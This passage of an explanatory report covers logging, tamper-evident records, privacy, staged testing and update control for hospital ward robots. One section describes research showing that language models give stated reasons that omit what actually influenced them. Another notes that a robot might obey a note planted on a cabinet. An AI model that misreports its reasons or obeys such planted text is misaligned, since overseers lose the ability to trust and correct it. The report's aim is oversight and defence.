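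The one-year rule applies to software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, even if the safety system itself does not evolve. If the night-ward robot's vision-language-action model counts as self-evolving, the rule covers the decisions of the robot's fixed-rule monitor, although the robot is not high-risk under the AI Act. A manufacturer that considers the model "frozen" at the time of sale will presumably deny that the rule applies, so the hospital should ask for one year of monitor records in the contract.

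"Intervention" probably has a narrow meaning here. The regulation uses the word elsewhere for servicing or tampering with software and hardware, so it may not cover a nurse pressing the stop button.

Both retention rules also exist "exclusively" to let the manufacturer demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They give the hospital and the patient no right to see the data. Because of the word "exclusively", a manufacturer might argue that it may not use the data for any other purpose. The hospital can avoid that argument by requiring its own event log, separate from the manufacturer's compliance records.

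Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information, start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. An operator who steers the robot's hand towards a shelf is teleoperating it, which goes well beyond supervision, so the log should record separately when supervision and teleoperation were active.

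A more detailed European standard, prEN 50742, is in draft. Its catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), lists tracing logs and evidence collection among the standard's subjects.

### The AI Act and HIPAA

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The article lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the manufacturer of a medical robot has to work out which events are relevant.

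Providers must keep these logs for at least six months if they control them, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, also only for logs they control. If a Class IIa robot sends its log straight to the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may have no log that it is legally required to keep.

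None of these three articles applies directly to a robot that is only a machine.

In the US, the main law on health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its audit rule, in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires hospitals to record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use electronic health information about identifiable patients. Each user must also have a unique name or number, so a shared login such as "night shift" would break the rules.

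The US Department of Health and Human Services' *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) describes audit trails as covering application processes as well as users. So when a robot's software opens a medicine order, the audit trail should record it, just as it would for a nurse. Another section of the rules, which GovInfo (2021) reproduces, requires regular reviews of audit logs.

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep written policies, and records of actions that the rules require them to document, for six years (eCFR, *§ 164.316 Policies and procedures and documentation requirements*). The section does not mention raw logs, though people often say the requirement covers them. A hospital could probably delete routine robot logs sooner, but it should keep its notes of each log review for six years.

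These rules will not change soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved its final security amendments from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm suspects only some of the proposals will be adopted.

HIPAA's audit rule can apply to a robot whether or not it is a medical device. A linen robot that stores only a map and a list of trips may fall outside the rule, but it is probably covered once it stores video of identifiable patients.

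| Rule | Record | Minimum period | Does it apply to tasks A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Safety software versions and interventions | 5 years after each upload | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Decisions of software-based safety systems | 1 year | Yes, if the robot's behaviour counts as self-evolving |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic event logs kept by the provider | 6 months | Not directly; through machinery law by August 2028 if high-risk |
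| AI Act, Article 26 | Logs under the hospital's control | 6 months | No, apart from separately listed uses |
| HIPAA audit controls | Activity in systems with patient information | None stated | Yes, if the robot's systems contain or use such information |
| HIPAA documentation | Policies and required records of actions | 6 years | Same as above |

### Black boxes for robots

Since the law doesn't specify most of the fields, a hospital might prefer to copy an existing specification. The closest is the "ethical black box", which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 as a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea but noted that researchers still had to determine what data to record, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

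*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. The recorder holds one record describing the robot, one summarising the recorder's contents, and many describing the robot's operation. The operating records have fields for commanded and actual joint positions, battery level, touch, camera images, sound, and decisions with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's movements.

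As it stands, the draft would be too weak for a hospital. Nearly all the operating fields are optional, including decisions and camera images, and so is the robot's version number. It has no dedicated field for the person who authorised a task or for a handover to a remote operator, although manufacturers can add their own fields. A hospital could keep the structure, make the optional fields compulsory and add the missing ones.

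When its memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. Flight recorders do the same after 17 to 25 hours, and some car recorders after only 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). That works for crashes because people notice them at once. If the robot puts the wrong box in a cabinet, nobody may notice for days, and by then the recorder could have overwritten the record. The robot should therefore copy its event log to a hospital server continuously. The copy would also survive if the robot fell down the stairs and damaged its recorder.

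IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard for transparency in autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for groups including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. Whoever applies the standard chooses the level, so a claim that a robot conforms to IEEE 7001 means little unless the seller names the group and the level.

The Technical University of Munich and the University of Graz developed a data recorder for GARMI, a nursing robot, in a project that ended in 2023. According to Medical Xpress' *More transparency needed in human-robot interactions in nursing care, researchers say* (2024), the recorder stores all interactions with the robot and replays them in a virtual, anonymised form. A nurse could watch a replay of a rehabilitation session without seeing the patient's face.

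This is a good compromise for task C, where the positions of the patient's body and the robot's arm matter most. It would be less useful for task B if the replay left out the label on the box. Colleagues could also still identify the patient with the face removed, because they know who was in the room at the time. The article, which the Munich university provided, gives no figures on how accurately the recorder reconstructs an accident.

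### Proving that nobody changed the log

After an injury, the manufacturer, the operator's employer and the hospital may all have a reason to alter the log. The hospital can use a hash chain to make alterations detectable, although it can't prevent every one.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same data always give the same value, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it. In a hash chain, the value for each entry also depends on the value before it:

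h(i) = H(h(i−1) + entry i)

H is the hash function, and the plus sign joins the two pieces of data end to end. Suppose somebody edits entry 4952 in the sample log so that the software appears to have been in control. Its value changes, which changes the value for entry 4953, and so on to the end of the log.

The chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can edit an entry and recalculate every later value, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most for a full day's log. The latest value must therefore be stored somewhere the vendor cannot change it. If the robot sends it to a hospital server every minute, the vendor cannot rewrite anything older than a minute without causing a mismatch. The robot should also send the entry number, so that the hospital can tell if someone cuts off the end of the log.

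Since the hospital may also be a defendant, a third party such as a time-stamping service should hold a copy of the values. They take up less than 50 kilobytes a day and reveal nothing about patients. Some research designs use a blockchain, which spreads copies of a similar chain among several parties. For one hospital and one vendor, depositing the latest value with a third party is much simpler and gives most of the benefit.

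Winfield and colleagues' draft uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental errors but not deliberate tampering, because a forger can easily recalculate it. The draft also calls for a 64-bit checksum but provides a field of eight hexadecimal characters, which holds only 32 bits.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it. If the software wrongly records that a cabinet is locked, the chain will preserve the error. The best check is a record from a separate system, such as the cabinet's own log.

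Hash chains can also make it harder to delete personal data when privacy law requires it, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. The solution is to keep images and personal details in separate files and put only their hashes in the chain. The hospital can then delete a file and still verify the rest of the log. A short item such as a patient number needs a long random number added before hashing, because otherwise someone could hash every possible patient number until one matched. The hospital deletes the random number along with the file.

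### Clocks and patient records

An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without correction, the clocks in the robot and the operator's console could differ by 12 seconds or more. The log might then show the operator taking over after a collision when the operator was already in control before it. Winfield and colleagues' draft records the robot's time and the recorder's time separately for this reason.

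The robot, console, cabinet and lift should set their clocks from the same server. If the lag between a command and the resulting movement is similar to the surgical humanoid's 156 milliseconds, clocks that agree to within 10 milliseconds would be enough to separate the two. The robot should log the size of each clock correction. It should also number its entries in sequence to preserve the order of events even if the clock jumps.

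The robot should record times in UTC, which has no summer time. In Central Europe, the hour between two and three in the morning happens twice on the last Sunday in October, during the night shift, so a local time in that hour could refer to either of two moments.

The event log must also link to the patient's record, preferably without containing the patient's name. In task B, order 5520 identifies the request in the pharmacy system. If the box is ward stock, nobody knows yet which patient will receive it. The nurse who later gives the tablets completes the link by scanning the box and the patient's wristband. The box needs its own serial number for this, because item 8841 identifies only the type of medicine.

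For task C, the patient's notes should record that a robot helped them stand and include the number of the matching log entry. A doctor who finds a bruise the next day might otherwise not know that a robot was involved.

### When the robot gives a reason

A model's stated reason for an action can be plausible without being the cause, so a field in which the robot explains each action may not record why it acted. EU machinery law nevertheless encourages such a field, because it requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.

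Experiments show that a language model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, and both experiments used written questions, so these figures can't be applied to a robot's arm movements.

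The problem may be worse for a robot, because one part of its software may choose the movement while another writes the explanation, possibly after the movement has begun. An explanation such as "I took this box because the label matched" could then be a guess, written without access to the process that chose the movement.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that LIME and SHAP, two common methods of explaining a model by analysing it, explain single predictions but cannot reconstruct the series of decisions that led to an incident. It proposes TRACE, a design that builds audit requirements into the robot's decision-making from the start. The sample log supports the criticism of LIME and SHAP. The wrong-box error resulted from two failed grasps, a handover and an operator's choice, and an analysis of one grasp would miss most of that.

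Researchers have also combined a tamper-resistant recorder for mobile robots with a language model that turns the recorded data into explanations for non-experts. This could save an investigator hours of reading. But the model may fill gaps with plausible details, so each sentence it writes should cite, by number, the log entries it is based on.

A fixed rule is much easier to explain than a model's decision. If the monitor limits the robot to 0.7 m/s because a patient is half a metre away, anyone can check the reason by putting the logged distance into the formula. The log should therefore have separate fields for "rule applied" and "reason stated by the model", and no one should treat the model's stated reason as a finding.

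To find out what caused a model's choice, an engineer can rerun the model on the saved inputs and change one at a time. If the model still chooses the same box after the engineer blanks out the label in the image, the label wasn't the reason. This works only if the robot saved the model version, any random settings and the exact inputs: the instruction, the camera images after any resizing, and the joint positions. Some models give slightly different outputs for the same inputs, so the engineer may need dozens of reruns. The robot should save all of this data for every grasp of a medicine box and every blocked movement.

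### How much to store, and for how long

Video takes up almost all the space. Suppose the robot works 20 hours a day and has three cameras, each producing 4 megabits a second:

3 × 4 Mbit/s × 72,000 s / 8 = 108,000 MB, or 108 GB a day

At 100 one-kilobyte entries a minute, the event log comes to 120 MB a day, about one nine-hundredth as much. Joint data fall in between. A robot with 30 joints that saves three four-byte numbers per joint 200 times a second produces about 5.2 GB a day.

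The right period for each record depends on how long a problem can stay hidden and how much the record reveals about people. These periods are suggestions:

| Record | Per day | Keep for | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine video | 108 GB | 3 days | 324 GB | Covers a weekend; staff usually notice a fall or collision by then |
| Joint positions and forces | 5.2 GB | 30 days | 156 GB | Shows a gradually failing joint, and reveals little about patients |
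| Still images of boxes and scans | 40 MB | 6 months | 7 GB | A wrong medicine can stay in a cabinet for weeks |
| Event log | 120 MB | 3 years | 131 GB | Matches the usual time limit for a product liability claim |
| Software versions and repairs | Under 1 MB | 10 years | Under 4 GB | Matches the usual overall limit for such claims |

The figure for still images assumes 20 deliveries a day and ten 200-kilobyte images per delivery. The retention periods for the event log and software records are longer than the minimums in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act.

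A patient who discovers an injury late could still sue after the event log has been deleted. Ten years of event logs would be cheap to store, since they would need only 438 GB, about as much as four days of video. But the log records when each nurse gave orders, and replacing names with codes would not fully protect the nurses, because someone with an old staff rota could match those times to shifts. A hospital that wants to keep the log for ten years should be able to justify that to its staff.

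Three days of video is enough only if the hospital saves the important parts before the robot overwrites them. The robot should automatically save the ten minutes before and after any contact with a person, emergency stop, operator takeover or failed scan, which takes 1.8 GB per event. Nurses should also have a button that does this, because the software may not detect that a patient was frightened. The hospital should keep these files until any investigation and possible claim are over.

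### Cameras at the bedside

A robot that records everything helps investigators, but it also films people who are ill, half-dressed or confused. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The hospital needs a legal ground for recording, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must delete data it no longer needs. It will probably also have to do a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people it records. When the GDPR requires this assessment, deployers of high-risk systems must use information supplied by the provider to complete it under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission.

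datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, an article on a German data protection site, describes the AI Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That baseline covers automatically generated event logs. It would be a poor justification for keeping six months of continuous bedside video, which would also come to nearly 20 terabytes.

Sound recording needs even tighter limits. The robot has to listen for instructions, and on a ward it will also pick up diagnoses and family arguments. It could process sound in memory and save only the few seconds that contain an instruction.

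Remote operators see all of this live. The hospital should log who opened which camera and for how long, and should switch the view off when the operator isn't supervising or steering. To protect patients further, the software could blur people in the background but leave anyone within the robot's reach visible, since blurring them could hide a hand resting on the robot's arm. If the operator works for an outside company, HIPAA generally requires a contract that limits how the company uses patient information. Under the GDPR, live access from a country outside the European Economic Area counts as a data transfer and has to meet extra conditions.

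Vendors have a strong reason to want the recordings, because robot models learn from examples and film of real wards is scarce. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles recordings for the hospital may use them only on the hospital's instructions. If it trains its own models on them, it needs a separate legal basis. In the US, the vendor would usually need either patients' authorisation or recordings without identifying details. One accepted de-identification method requires removing full-face images, voice prints and most dates.

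Sharing some recordings for training can be reasonable, since a robot is more likely to bump into a walking frame if its model was trained without examples of one. The contract should ban training on the hospital's recordings by default and allow it only for specific material, such as failed grasps with no people in the picture. The hospital should settle this at the start, because a vendor can delete a video but may not be able to remove its influence from a trained model.

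### What staff think about being recorded

Song, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions and Potential Applications of Robotics for Task Automation*, interviewed 15 intensive care clinicians (seven nurses, six doctors and two advanced practice providers) in the southeastern United States between January and August 2023. The clinicians suggested 78 tasks for robots, 50 of them in direct patient care, and preferred to hand over routine work that needs little clinical judgement. In a questionnaire, they reported being less comfortable with humanoid robots and robots that express emotions than with other kinds.

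All 15 raised concerns. Ten said that robots in patients' rooms must comply with HIPAA, and five thought that robots with cameras and microphones would increase the risk of privacy breaches. Three pointed out that intensive care patients already have little privacy, because their rooms have glass walls and doors that let staff watch them. Two accepted monitoring if it improved response times and care, and if the data stayed secure.

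Participants also disagreed about recording staff. One worried about recordings "being used against staff", while three said that clinicians who follow the rules shouldn't worry about the hospital recording them. Other suggestions were a light that shows when the robot is recording and a mention of robots on the treatment consent form.

These counts come from 15 volunteers in one health system, so they can't show how common each view is. Only one person mentioned recordings being used against staff, but others may share that fear and not have thought of it in the interview. Only six participants had ever encountered a non-surgical robot in health care, so the group was mostly imagining what such robots would be like.

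Even careful staff may have reason to fear the recordings. A nurse who misses one wrong label in three years may have done her job well, but a video of the mistake would look terrible. If staff expect managers to search the recordings for faults, they may avoid the robot or cover its camera while they work.

The hospital should agree on rules with staff representatives before the robot arrives. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over equipment that can monitor employees. Ward managers should not be able to browse the log, and two people from different departments should have to approve each request to open video. The log should also record every viewing. The hospital can promise not to use the recordings for performance reviews, but it should tell staff that a court may still order it to hand over the recordings.

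## Testing the robot, widening its tasks and approving updates

Usable records give the hospital evidence for deciding when to let the robot do more. A sensible order is bench tests, simulation, trials in an empty ward, supervised use, limited use on one ward and then wider use. Before the first test, the hospital should write down what the robot must achieve at each stage and what would return it to an earlier one. Setting these criteria early matters because by the time the robot reaches patients, the hospital will have paid for it and probably announced it, and people will be tempted to interpret a poor result leniently.

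### Six stages with a way back

For tasks A and B, the conditions could look like this. The numbers are suggestions.

| Stage | What happens | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Engineers test stops, grasps and the barcode scanner in a workshop | 60 stops under full load stay within the specified distance; the scanner rejects 300 of 300 wrong boxes | A part or program that affects these results changes |
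| Simulation | Software repeats both tasks in a digital copy of the ward | The robot handles every listed situation, and simulated stops match the bench results | The real robot does something the simulation had ruled out |
| Empty ward | The robot works on a closed ward where staff play patients | 300 deliveries pass without a contact or an undetected failure | Either occurs |
| Supervised use | A trained person walks beside the robot | 300 deliveries pass in which nobody has to step in to prevent harm | Somebody has to |
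| Limited use | The robot serves one ward at fixed hours | 3,000 deliveries pass without harm, and staff answer alerts in the agreed time | Someone is hurt, or a wrong medicine stays in a cabinet |
| Wider use | The hospital adds one ward, task or shift at a time | Each addition has passed the stages it affects | Same as for limited use |

The robot should go back to the earliest test stage that could have revealed the fault. If the scanner misread a crumpled label, the robot should return to bench testing, even if the error was found on the ward.

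If the hospital restarts the count after every failure and waits for 300 clean deliveries in a row, a robot can pass without having improved. One that fails in 1% of deliveries will eventually reach 300, after about 1,900 deliveries on average. The hospital should restart the count only after someone has found and fixed the cause of the failure, and it should keep the earlier failures in the file.

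Some problems call for restricting what a robot may do for only one night. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose withholding, downgrading or suspending the authority of software that prepares or carries out clinical orders when the conditions that supported that authority fail. If no remote operator is on duty, the night-ward robot could still carry linen but not medicines. They also point out that greater autonomy is optional, so a hospital may decide to keep a task under supervision permanently.

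Task C needs a separate sequence of tests, first with a weighted dummy and then with healthy volunteers in a safety harness. Patients should take part only after that, in a formal clinical investigation.

### What two published frameworks ask for

Kernbach and colleagues propose a similar sequence for operating rooms. The robot first has to show basic skills in the laboratory, such as grasping and handing over objects, and is scored on measures such as the share of objects it places correctly. It then has to show the same skills in other settings, including simulations and lower-risk places such as homes, and after that in a realistic operating room without a patient. Clinical use begins only after these three steps. The robot starts by cleaning and preparing rooms between operations (stage 1), then takes on work that circulating and scrub nurses do, closer to the sterile field (stage 2).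 High-risk surgical manoeuvres stay out of scope until the robot has succeeded in all the earlier stages.

They want testers in the patient-free room to measure whether the robot understood an instruction separately from whether it carried it out. This is good advice for a ward too. They cite an earlier robotic scrub nurse that recognised 94.2% of spoken commands in controlled tests. At ten orders a night, that rate would mean an average of more than one misheard order every two nights, and improving the robot's grip would not reduce those errors.

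Stage 1 poses different risks from task A. No patient is on the table when a robot cleans an operating room between cases, whereas the linen robot may meet a confused patient in a dim corridor. A hospital that treated "logistics" as low-risk because of this framework would be relying on a judgement made about operating rooms between cases.

The other framework, *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, published in the journal npj Health Systems, proposes six safety gates and a set of safeguards for robots run by large, general-purpose AI models. According to Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, it recommends safety checks throughout the robot's life and requires encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logging. It also recommends input filters that respond to meaning instead of keywords, and red-teaming, in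 which testers try to trick the model with misleading text, images and sound.

Kernbach and colleagues mostly ask whether the robot is competent enough for the next task, while the six-gate article focuses more on someone attacking or misleading the robot. The two complement each other because a robot could pass every grasping test and still obey a note that a visitor has taped to a cabinet.

| Condition | Framework | Can a hospital measure it? |
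|---|---|---|
| Share of objects placed correctly | Kernbach and colleagues | Yes |
| Instructions understood, apart from tasks completed | Kernbach and colleagues | Yes |
| Skills carry over to new settings | Kernbach and colleagues | Only for the settings tested |
| "Predefined safety thresholds" before stage 2 | Kernbach and colleagues | Only after somebody sets the numbers |
| Encryption, authentication, access controls and logging | Six gates | Present or absent, though presence does not prove quality |
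| Resistance to red-teaming | Six gates | Partly: few successful attacks may mean weak testers |
| Filters that respond to meaning | Six gates | Yes, as an error rate on a fixed set of inputs |

Kernbach and colleagues' proposal is weakest on the safety threshold, which matters most. It calls for phases with quantitative validation, but the main text sets no limit on how often the robot may fall or touch someone and still advance to the next phase. That may be reasonable in a proposal covering many tasks, but it leaves the hardest decision to the hospital.

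A good success rate should not be enough on its own. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, argue that competence is necessary, but that what a robot may do should depend on whether people can recover from its credible failures. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and whether its consequences have a limit. Much the same questions decide how closely people should supervise a task, and for a patient's fall in task C, the answer to at least two of them can be no. On this view, 3,000 perfect transfers would not justify letting the robot do task C with no one beside the patient. The proposal still needs empirical testing, as Liu and Liu acknowledge, but it corrects a weakness in schemes that expand what a robot may do on the basis of good behaviour alone.

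### Putting the argument in a safety case

A safety case explains why test results show that a robot is safe, something the results don't explain themselves. The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

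Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. Two claims support this, one about operation within defined conditions and the other about operation outside them. To support the first, the developer must identify the hazardous situations, specify how the system must behave to control them, and show that the design produces that behavior. At important points, the developer must also justify confidence in the argument, for example by showing that the list of hazards is complete enough.

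For task B, the lower levels might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The right box reaches the cabinet | Scans from test deliveries and tests with wrong boxes | A supplier moves the barcode to another side |
| The robot hurts nobody on the way | Stopping tests under load | The hospital lays a new floor |
| A failure reaches someone who can deal with it | Response times on busy nights | The ward drops from two night nurses to one |
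| Outside its limits, the robot parks safely | Tests with a broken lift, a lost network and a fire alarm | Someone stores trolleys in the parking place |

The last column is the most useful to the hospital, because most of these changes happen without anyone modifying the robot. A ward manager who cuts the night staff, for example, may not realize that part of the safety case depended on them.

A UK project on intravenous medicines shows why the argument has to cover the ward as well as the machine. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a study of infusion technology in intensive care, where staff already make many errors in preparing and giving these medicines. The researchers identified four scenarios with different levels of automation and used them to explore what people thought about risk, handovers and investigating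 accidents. They then applied three kinds of analysis. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method maps how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident. The second method goes through a task step by step and predicts the errors people might make. The third is a clinical safety approach from NHS Digital.

The project recommends that developers design for handovers between clinicians and the machine, for staff's awareness of what it is doing, and for day-to-day variation in how people do the same job. It also recommends analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway. Suppose an autonomous pump raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug just as one nurse hands over to another. A laboratory test of the pump would not reveal the danger, which is that the second nurse thinks the old dose is still running. The project also recommends training to maintain clinicians' core skills, because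 they would struggle to take over a job they no longer practise.

For the robot, the third claim in the table will therefore probably be harder to support than the first. Engineers can run the scanner test in an afternoon, but response times depend on which nurses are working and how ill the patients are.

The guidance from Hawkins and colleagues assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers work before deployment. A hospital therefore has to make sure the term is defined and keep the safety case up to date after deployment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, would widen the case to include privacy and equity. That would bring in awkward trade-offs, such as whether a camera that prevents collisions may stay on beside a patient who is washing.

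### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the chance of harm in one run is p. If runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the true rate of harmful events could still be as high as 1 in 100. The hospital needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That takes 500 days at 60 runs a day, or more than eight years at ten deliveries a night. If one harmful event occurs during testing, the hospital needs about 47,000 runs in total.

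Even a small trial with no failures cannot rule out a high failure rate. Nandi describes a robot that performed the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It succeeded all eight times, which is impressive, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% (calculated with the exact equation, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few runs).

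Even 1 in 10,000 is not obviously good enough. At 60 runs a day, it allows about two harmful events a year.

The hospital should count encounters with patients as well as runs. If the linen robot meets a patient on only one run in 20, then 30,000 runs without harm contain 1,500 encounters, and the upper bound on harm per encounter is 1 in 500. Reassuring figures from a quiet ward may therefore not hold on a busy one.

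### Ways to learn faster

No hospital will wait eight years, so hospitals need other evidence. Near misses are the obvious source because they are more common than injuries. A hospital could count every time the runtime monitor brakes hard with a person within half a metre. If the rate falls from eight per 1,000 runs in March to two per 1,000 in June, something has probably improved.

A count of near misses shouldn't rely on staff reports. *Beyond Human Error* (Yun and van Zundert, 2026) says that voluntary reporting in intensive care misses about 98% of the medication errors that active observation finds. If the same held for robots, staff would report about two of every 100 near misses. The robot's own log doesn't depend on staff, but it has a worse problem, because it omits near misses the robot doesn't notice. It records a near miss when the robot brakes late, but if the robot never notices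 a patient, it records nothing until the robot hits her. Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to injuries for these robots, so the count can show a trend but can't give an injury rate.

Yun and van Zundert suggest also measuring rescue rates, the share of risks that staff or equipment intercept before a patient comes to harm. The hospital can test this deliberately. Suppose the robot picks no wrong box in 300 deliveries, and the scanner rejects all 300 wrong boxes that testers put into the robot's hand. Each failure rate is then below about 1 in 100. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the chance of both together is below 1 in 10,000, after 600 trials instead of 30,000. (With two 95% bounds, confidence in the combined result is at least 90%.)

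This shortcut probably gives the most benefit for the effort of anything in the test programme, provided that the model and the scanner do not fail on the same boxes. Testers should check this using torn labels, glossy boxes and medicines with near-identical packaging. The shortcut also does not help with collisions unless the robot has a second, separate way of detecting people.

Simulation can produce a million runs overnight, but the 3/n bound then applies only to the simulated robot. Simulation is most useful for finding situations worth testing physically. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Mathias Unberath uses digital replicas to test how a robot handles unfamiliar situations before it moves to a physical room. For the ward, engineers could vary the lighting, the position of a walking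 frame and the moment a patient steps out of a doorway. They should then repeat a sample of these runs with the real robot, particularly those the simulated robot barely passed. Sun and colleagues' stop monitor performed noticeably worse when the floor had more grip, which a simulation with only one kind of floor would not have shown.

Pooling records with other hospitals could also help, since ten hospitals with 3,000 clean runs each would have the 30,000 between them. But the pooled figure is an average, and each hospital's own runs rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000. A hospital with a steep ramp could have a rate of harm several times higher than the rest without anyone noticing. Pooling also requires the same software, loads and definition of harm, and hospitals with bad results may be slower to share them. The manufacturer is the natural choice to collect the data but also has the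 most to lose from them, so the hospital should ask for the full list of sites, including those that stopped using the robot.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In Utah, supervision of one medical AI loosens as the number of cases grows. In October 2026, the state approved a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians review a weekly sample. The system can choose only from approved treatments, currently all applied to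 the skin.

An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%.

Nolla's numbers would be far too small for a robot. At 60 runs a day, it would finish the first stage within two days and the second about eight days later. Those ten days might not include a fire alarm or a resuscitation. After 100 runs without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs would be about 3%. After 600, it would be 0.5%, which at 60 runs a day is one harmful run every three or four days. Such rates are easier to accept for acne cream, because a patient who gets a rash can stop using it.

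Later review cannot prevent a collision, but it could catch a wrong medicine in task B if a pharmacist checks the night's deliveries before the morning medicine round. Checking only 10% of the deliveries would be much less effective. If the robot makes ten deliveries a night and brings a wrong medicine once in 500, a 10% sample would catch fewer than one error a year on average, and none in almost half of all years. A scanner can check every box, so the hospital has no reason to sample them.

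Doctronic's rule is the better model because a good record with one class of drug doesn't count towards another. A robot should likewise have to qualify for autonomy separately for each task and ward, since delivering 3,000 loads of linen provides very little evidence of how well it would handle medicines.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that such pilots turn continuous human review into occasional review. The same objection would apply to a robot unless automatic checks on every run replace the human ones. To avoid a similar dispute,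 a hospital should have its nurses and pharmacists help set the thresholds.

Meeting a threshold does not replace legal permission either. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system needs FDA review. A US hospital would likewise have to consider device law before using a linen robot for task C, however many clean runs the robot had completed.

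### Why an update can void the evidence

These runs are evidence about only one version of the software. When a programmer corrects one line of a conventional program, another engineer can often work out what else the change affects. But retraining a vision-language-action model changes millions of numbers at once, so a model that has learned to grip a new bottle may have become worse at opening drawers without anyone knowing to record it in the release notes.

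Frequent updates also limit how much anyone can learn about each version. If the manufacturer replaces the model every 30 days and the robot makes 60 runs a day, each version completes 1,800 runs. Even if every run is clean, the upper bound never gets below 1 in 600.

The hospital can avoid this only by not relying on the model for safety. If the monitor, the scanner and the braking system stay the same when the model changes, most of the evidence about them remains valid, though the new model may put them in situations the old one never did. The contract should therefore require the manufacturer to release changes to the model separately from changes to the safety functions.

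US law lets medical device manufacturers get planned updates authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Metavert's *AI Safety in Healthcare* describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans as a formal mechanism for iterative updates to AI models. Similarly, when a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, the AI Act does not require another conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

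A plan might allow the manufacturer of the robot in task C to retrain the model on more kinds of walking frame, as long as the model still passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer could not use the plan to give the robot a new purpose, such as lifting patients from the floor. The FDA does not review updates to the linen and medicine robot, because it is not a medical device.

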